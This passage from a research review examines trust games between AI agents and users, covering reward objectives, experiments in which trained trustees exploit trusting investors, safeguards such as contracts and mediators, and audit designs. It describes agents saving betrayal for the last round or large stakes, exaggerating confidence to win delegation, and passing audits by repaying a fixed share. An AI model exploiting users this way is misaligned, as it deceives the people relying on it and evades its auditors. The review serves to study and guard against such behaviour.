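The method would be harder to use in a trust game. Morri and colleagues say that both players need the same available actions and game logic, even if their payoffs differ. Investors and trustees make different decisions, so a trustee that has never invested has no experience of investing to draw on. An agent that played both roles, like those in the simulations by Zheng and colleagues, might learn what investing is like. A shopping assistant has never bought a bad washing machine, so it has no such experience from which to estimate a buyer's loss. Even if it could estimate the loss correctly, the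 added term would work like the weight w, and the agent would repay in the last round only if that weight were above 1.

Altmann and colleagues took the opposite approach and let agents tell one another their rewards. Their method, called DRIVE, uses the differences between these rewards to adjust each agent's own. In the prisoner's dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and its victim, so that cooperating is always better. Unlike methods with fixed bonuses, DRIVE kept working when the researchers changed the scale of the payoffs during training. But it depends on truthful reports, and the researchers acknowledge that an agent could lie to impose unjustified penalties on others. Customers asked to report their losses might also exaggerate.

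### What it costs to make an agent share

Agents that share unconditionally do badly against selfish partners, as the sum-trained models did in Trust-and-Split. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) also notes that, in earlier work on language models, ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could make the models easier to exploit.

Being too generous poses limited risk to an agent that acts only as a trustee, because it can give away only what it has received. Even if it repays everything, it ends with no less than if the investor had sent nothing. The risk is greater when an agent also has to rely on others. For example, an assistant that negotiates with a seller's agent on a user's behalf may concede too much, leaving the user with a worse deal.

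Conditional sharing reduces this risk but makes repayment in the last round less certain. Under Advantage Alignment, for example, the trustee loses exactly what the investor gains from a repayment, so the training favours repayment only if the trustee's recent results have been good enough.

Measuring the user's earnings is probably the greater practical difficulty. Koster and colleagues knew exactly how much each person took home. A developer who wants to reward an assistant for a buyer's benefit has to estimate how useful the purchased machine turned out to be and what a better choice would have cost. Hindsight feedback provides only part of this information. The assistant will learn to improve whatever the estimate covers, but it may still exploit the buyer in ways the estimate misses.

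An agent that learns to share in training may not share elsewhere. Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four other games with new names for the two actions. Models trained with the penalty still almost never defected against a cooperator. Those trained on the sum cooperated regardless of the payoffs, even in a game where defecting would have produced the higher total, so they seem to have learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the sum. Behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the action names used in training, which suggests that the models had partly learned to prefer particular words.

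In *MoralReason* (2025), reinforcement learning shifted a model's answers towards utilitarian or deontological reasoning, including on moral dilemmas unlike those in training. It was less successful with virtue ethics. But a model doesn't give up any reward by answering a dilemma morally, so this is weak evidence about what a trustee would do with someone's money.

| Objective | Last-round behaviour | Evidence | Known failure |
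|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | Repays nothing | MAX repaid nothing in round ten | Investors who trust it at the end lose everything they send |
| Sum of both players' earnings | Indifferent | Language models shared in Trust-and-Split and cooperated in the study by Tennant and colleagues | Leaves the division open; selfish partners can exploit it |
| Own earnings + w × user's earnings | Everything if w > 1, nothing if w < 1 | *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* analyses how much reward sharing different games need | No weight favours an intermediate share |
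| Own earnings − b × lead | Repays up to equality if b > 1/2, otherwise nothing | Agents gave away apples in the study by Hughes and colleagues | Weights need tuning for each game; agents are exploitable |
| Gap only | Repays up to equality | FAIR narrowed the gap with people | Rates 15 each as highly as 30 each |
| Rule with a penalty | Repays the required share if the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule | Models avoided defecting against cooperators in the study by Tennant and colleagues | Ignores whatever the rule leaves out; a fixed penalty fails at high stakes |
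| People's total earnings | Repays everything | People earned more in the study by Koster and colleagues, with the agent on the investor's side | Nobody has tested it in the trustee's role; leaves the division between users open |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | As with w, if it can estimate the user's earnings | Selfish agents learned to cooperate with it in the study by Morri and colleagues | Exploitable without switching; needs both sides to have similar roles |
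| Advantage Alignment | Repays only after sufficiently good recent results | Small language models shared and resisted greedy partners | Needs the other side's rewards in training; two of eight runs ended in greed |

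## Which users lose most, and what protects them?

A trustee that repays only to attract later investments has no reason to repay an investor who keeps sending money regardless, so such investors should lose the most. Zhang and colleagues tested trained trustees against four language models with very different investing habits.

### Four language models as investors

Zhang and colleagues first had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 play against a trustee that repaid at random. They fitted a network to each model's investments and trained a MAX and a FAIR trustee against that network. They then ran 50 simulations of each model with its own trustees. These models are several generations old, so the results illustrate a mechanism rather than how current systems behave.

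| Investor | Investing habit | MAX earned | Investor earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | High, even after low repayments | 377 | 74 to 223 (calculated) |
| People, in the original experiment | High, even after low repayments | 273 | 109 to 273 (calculated) |
| Gemini-1.5 | Moderate, rising steeply after high repayments | 205 | 224 |
| GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | Low, rarely above 10 of the 20 units | Less than the investor | More than MAX |

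As before, the two players share 200 units plus twice the total investment. Because MAX earned 377 units, GPT-3.5 lost money unless it invested more than 18.85 of its 20 units per round on average.

Gemini-1.5 and its trustee, MAX, earned 429 units together, so Gemini must have invested 114.5 units in total, which tripled to 343.5. MAX returned 138.5 of them, or 40%. Gemini finished with 24 units more than the 200 it would have kept by never investing, and it earned more than MAX. MAX had the same objective as it did against GPT-3.5, but it had to return more to keep Gemini investing.

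GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 protected themselves by investing little. The MAX trustee made occasional high repayments to keep them investing, but still earned less than they did. The two models also reduced their investments with the FAIR trustee, even when it offered moderate repayments. Both sides earned little as a result, whereas people and their FAIR trustee both did well.

Smaller investments reduce the loss and the gain by the same proportion. An investor who sends 20 units in each of ten rounds loses 200 to a trustee who returns nothing and gains 100 from one who returns half. An investor who sends 5 each round loses 50 or gains 25. To do better, the investor has to send more to good partners than to bad ones, as Gemini did by reacting strongly to high repayments.

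Some of the difference between the models may come from training, because each MAX learned from an imperfect imitation of its investor, and some imitations may have been better than others.

### How people adjust their trust

People distinguish between good and bad partners. In the meta-analysis by Duncan and colleagues, raising the share a partner returned by 10 percentage points changed the movement in trust between the first and last rounds by about 0.3 standard deviations. The only statistically significant result among the 21 other terms in their model was that trust developed less favourably with live human partners than with programmed ones. This is probably because people invest less when a game between humans is about to end, but with 21 terms, one such result could easily be due to chance. Duncan and colleagues also found signs of possible publication bias.

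In their simpler model of all 68 studies, people with no prior information about a partner kept their trust about level when the partner returned 42% of the multiplied money, and trusted less when the partner returned less. The studies used different multipliers, so the figure is only approximate, but it is above the break-even share of one third. If a trustee returned 35% every round, investments would probably shrink slowly, even though investors were making a small profit. People are therefore somewhat better protected against the weak form of exploitation than a purely profit-seeking investor would be.

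A warning can keep someone from trusting a bad partner at the start, but it also makes them slower to recognise a good one. In 13 studies that gave participants information about a partner's morality or trustworthiness, negative information cut the influence of the repayment rate by about two thirds.

Language models can show similar persistence. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models on prosocial or antisocial descriptions of AI users and had them play as investors with $10. After ten exchanges in which the partner reciprocated, the antisocial models sent $7.30 to a person described in general terms but $3.70 to an AI-assistant user. The prosocial models sent about $8.60 to each.

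### Why learning from repayments can backfire

Suppose each extra unit a trustee repays raises the investor's next investment by k units. If the trustee plans to keep that next investment, it gets back 3k units for the one it repaid, so repaying is profitable when k is above 1/3. The investor therefore has to reward repayment to get anything from a selfish trustee. An investor who never reacts has a k of zero and receives nothing.

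But when k is large, a trustee can win trust with a small repayment. In the earlier example with MAX, a repayment of 9 units raises the next investment from 4 to 20, so each unit repaid brings in more than five. A patient maximiser uses the investor's habit of investing more after being repaid. The investor correctly learns that the trustee has repaid so far, but the trustee repaid because it expected the investor to draw that conclusion.

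Users are better protected when their trust rises slowly and is hard to repair. In the earlier ten-round examples, the investor who trusted again after a single good repayment ended with 113 units, while the one who stopped investing permanently after a betrayal ended with 265.

### Are people more careful with algorithms?

People usually trust an algorithm somewhat less than a person. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues had participants play a trust game in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the partner, who still received the money. Participants trusted 62% of the time when ChatGPT decided and 74% when a person did. This appears to be the experiment that Petrova reported.

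*The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* (Liefooghe, Min and Aarts, 2023) found a larger gap. Its 101 participants alternated between the two roles, playing for points with no monetary value. They trusted a supposed human 43% of the time and an algorithm 23% of the time, although the same program played both. Trust also fell faster over the rounds with the algorithm. Participants still responded to their partner's behaviour, trusting 42% of the time when it honoured trust in three quarters of cases and 22% when it did so in a quarter. This response did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the supposed human.

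Believing that a partner is an AI doesn't always change how much people cooperate. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), which used groups and a prisoner's dilemma, found that cooperation depended on how the group behaved and not on this belief.

A brief description of motives can also remove the extra caution. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) gave 400 US residents 10 tokens each and a short description of the trustee.

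| Description of the trustee | Sent to a human | Sent to an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A partner who "wants what's best for you" | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| An opponent who "wants what's best for them" | 4.85 | 3.47 |

Telling users an agent's true objective might therefore protect them, though people still sent more than a third of their tokens to an AI agent described as self-interested. The result also means a company could win trust by describing a selfish agent as caring. Each token was worth only a penny, so people may react differently when more money is at stake.

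### Comparing safeguards between language models

Changing the rules of the interaction can protect investors who misjudge their partner. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such changes in four social dilemmas, including a trust game. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted every model to maximise its own points.

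In this trust game, both players choose at the same time. If the investor invests and the trustee shares, each gets 10. If the trustee keeps everything instead, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0. If the investor doesn't invest, they get 8 in total, whatever the trustee chooses. The average payoff per player is 10 when the investor invests and 4 otherwise, so it shows roughly how often investors trusted, but not how often trustees repaid.

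| Safeguard | Average payoff, trust game | Investors who invested (calculated) | Gain from cooperation achieved, all four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.56 | 9% | 7% |
| Repeated play with an unknown end | 9.31 | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, showing the partner's own record | 8.00 | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, also showing the records of past partners | 6.55 | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 8.83 | 81% | 70% |
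| Contract | 8.67 | 78% | 80% |

Repeated play worked best in the trust game and contracts worked best overall. Investors who kept losing money would presumably have stopped investing, so the high figure for repeated play suggests that trustees usually shared. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less. Average payoffs in the trust game reached 10 or very nearly 10 with repeated play, with mediators and with contracts.

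No people took part, and nobody had trained the models on the payoffs of these games. The results show that models told to be selfish can often identify why cooperation raises their payoff under these rules. An agent trained for its own reward might find ways around the rules.

### An end date the agent doesn't know

An agent that can't tell which round is the last can't save its betrayal for that round. In *CoopEval*, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. If the investor stops trusting after one betrayal, the same reasoning as for the discount factor shows that the trustee can expect 50 points from always sharing and 36 from betraying immediately. Sharing is better whenever the chance of another round is above 62.5%.

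A forgiving investor doesn't get this protection. Users can also reveal when they will leave, for example by cancelling a subscription or mentioning that they are moving abroad. If the agent's reward covers only one conversation, hiding the user's leaving date makes no difference.

### Small or staged stakes

Capping each investment limits how much a user can lose to a single betrayal. Raising the stakes gradually also gives the agent a reason to behave well early on, but it makes a later betrayal more profitable.

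Suppose a user normally invests 20 units, which are tripled to 60, and leaves for good after a betrayal. The agent returns half and keeps 30 each round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future relationship is worth 30 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 270 units to it. If the user makes one unusually large investment of X, the agent gains an extra 1.5X by keeping everything instead of half, but loses the 270. The agent earns more by betraying the user if X is above 180, nine times the usual amount. An agent might therefore advise honestly on household appliances for years and still cheat the same user over a house.

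A good record on small purchases is weak evidence about a much larger one. It would be safer to split a large commitment into parts, or to get independent advice on it. *CoopEval* doesn't test splitting commitments, and no experiment appears to have tried it against a trustee trained to maximise its own reward.

### Freedom to leave

A user who can invest with another partner can refuse terms that are only slightly better than not investing. If a rival returns half of a full investment, the user gets 30 units per round from that rival, so an agent that returns just over 20 should lose the user's business.

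The harder it is to switch agents, the less the current agent can return without losing the user. If switching takes 12 units of effort and the user expects three more rounds, the agent can return up to 4 units less per round than a rival before the user gains by leaving. If the rival returns 30 of the 60 units, the agent can return 26, or 43%, and keep the user. Easy transfer of data and settings between assistants would reduce this margin.

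The user also has to know what the rival would have returned. Comparing two shopping assistants is hard for someone who can't judge either recommendation, and rivals trained on the same reward may be no better. The people who played MAX couldn't switch partners, and *CoopEval* doesn't include that option either, so neither experiment shows how much switching would help.

### Reputation shared among users

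When users share records of an agent's behaviour, an agent that betrays one user also loses future business from others. In *CoopEval*, reputation was less effective than repeated play with the same partner. Giving models more information, including the records of a partner's past partners, made reputation even less effective. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may struggle with so much history.

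The models also responded to partners' records in a way that did little to reward cooperation. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, which should discourage betrayal. But they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

A reputation system for AI assistants would have to record outcomes, because in the shopping experiment the misleading assistant and the honest one got nearly the same immediate ratings. The records also need to stay with the company when it renames or replaces the agent.

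### Contracts and mediators

A contract can remove the incentive to exploit trust. In the *CoopEval* trust game, a trustee who has received an investment gets 20 points by keeping everything and 10 by sharing. If the trustee has agreed to give the investor 11 points whenever it keeps everything, doing so leaves it with only 9, so it does better by sharing. If it keeps everything anyway, the investor still ends with 11.

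A mediator chooses for players who delegate their decisions to it. It can announce in advance that it will invest and share if both players delegate, but will choose the uncooperative move for a player who delegates alone, to protect that player. Neither player can then gain by staying out and exploiting the other.

Tewolde and colleagues had the models propose contracts and mediators and vote on them. In the trust game, cooperation was stable under 83% of Claude's proposed contracts but only 50 to 67% of the other models'. Mediators were easier to design, and 80 to 89% of the proposed ones made delegation stable in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. But GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to the winning mediator.

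A contract can also favour one side. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 10.94 points in the trust game, while Qwen averaged 6.14. Users who couldn't assess the terms a company had written would be in a similar position to Qwen.

For the washing-machine buyer, a contract might require the company to refund its commission and the price difference if a better machine was on sale. Somebody would have to check, and the payment would have to exceed the company's gain from bad advice. If checks catch only one bad recommendation in four, the payment must be more than four times the gain.

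### How an auditor could test a trained agent

An auditor who can run the agent can test it on invented histories, changing one detail at a time, without waiting for it to betray a real user. For example, the auditor can show the agent a record of nine rounds in which it repaid half, followed by a new investment of 20. In one version the auditor tells it that this is round 10 of 10, and in another that it is round 10 of 20. Any consistent difference in repayment must come from the announced number of rounds.

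| What the auditor varies | Partner who always shares | Forward-looking maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Announced end, with the same history | Repays the same | Repays less in the last round |
| Size of the investment | Repays a fair share at every size | Keeps more when one investment is unusually large |
| Investor's trustingness | Repays both the same | Repays an investor who would leave, but not one who always invests |
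| Early or late round, with the same investment | Repays the same | Repays less late in the game |

An investor who always invests is an especially useful test case, because a reward-maximising agent gains nothing by repaying them. The agent needs enough rounds, or a long enough invented history, to recognise that the investor always invests.

Late repayments can be compared with early ones only when the investments are equal. FAIR's repayment rate also fell during the game, so an auditor who looked only at that decline could mistake FAIR for MAX. Checking total earnings and the final round would distinguish the two.

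An agent could also pass all four comparisons by returning 35% every time. The auditor therefore has to check both whether the repayment changes and how it compares with the equal-split share.

*The Confidence Game* (2026) uses a related design in which agents state their confidence before a user decides whether to delegate a task. Agents overstated their confidence more when the user trusted them more, and slightly more when their instructions gave greater weight to the current round. The experiments measured only first-round choices. Full exaggeration by a selfish agent in the second round was an assumption. An auditor should measure the last round directly, because theory predicts the largest change there.

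To test a shopping assistant, an auditor could supply a product catalogue with known commissions and measure how far each recommendation falls short of the best product for the buyer. The simulated buyer could say that this is a final purchase, raise the budget, or promise to check the advice. The tests should deliberately include vulnerable users, because an assistant may mislead only the few people who are susceptible. If 2% of user profiles trigger this behaviour, an auditor would need to choose 149 profiles at random for a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

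Auditors without access to the agent could look for signs of manipulation in users' behaviour. George and colleagues propose fitting a very small neural network to each user's choices and calculating where the user's preference settles when an option brings no reward. In the two-squares task, this value moved from −0.24 without manipulation to +1.11 with it. George and colleagues report in another version of the abstract that reactions to rewarded choices didn't shift significantly, so an auditor who examined only those would have missed the manipulation. People's behaviour before the manipulation also predicted how susceptible they were, with a correlation of −0.60.

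The abstract reports results for the two-squares and key-pressing tasks, but none for the trust game. An auditor who wanted to adapt the method could start with the 232 games that people played against a random trustee, which show how investments change when the trustee isn't trying to steer them.
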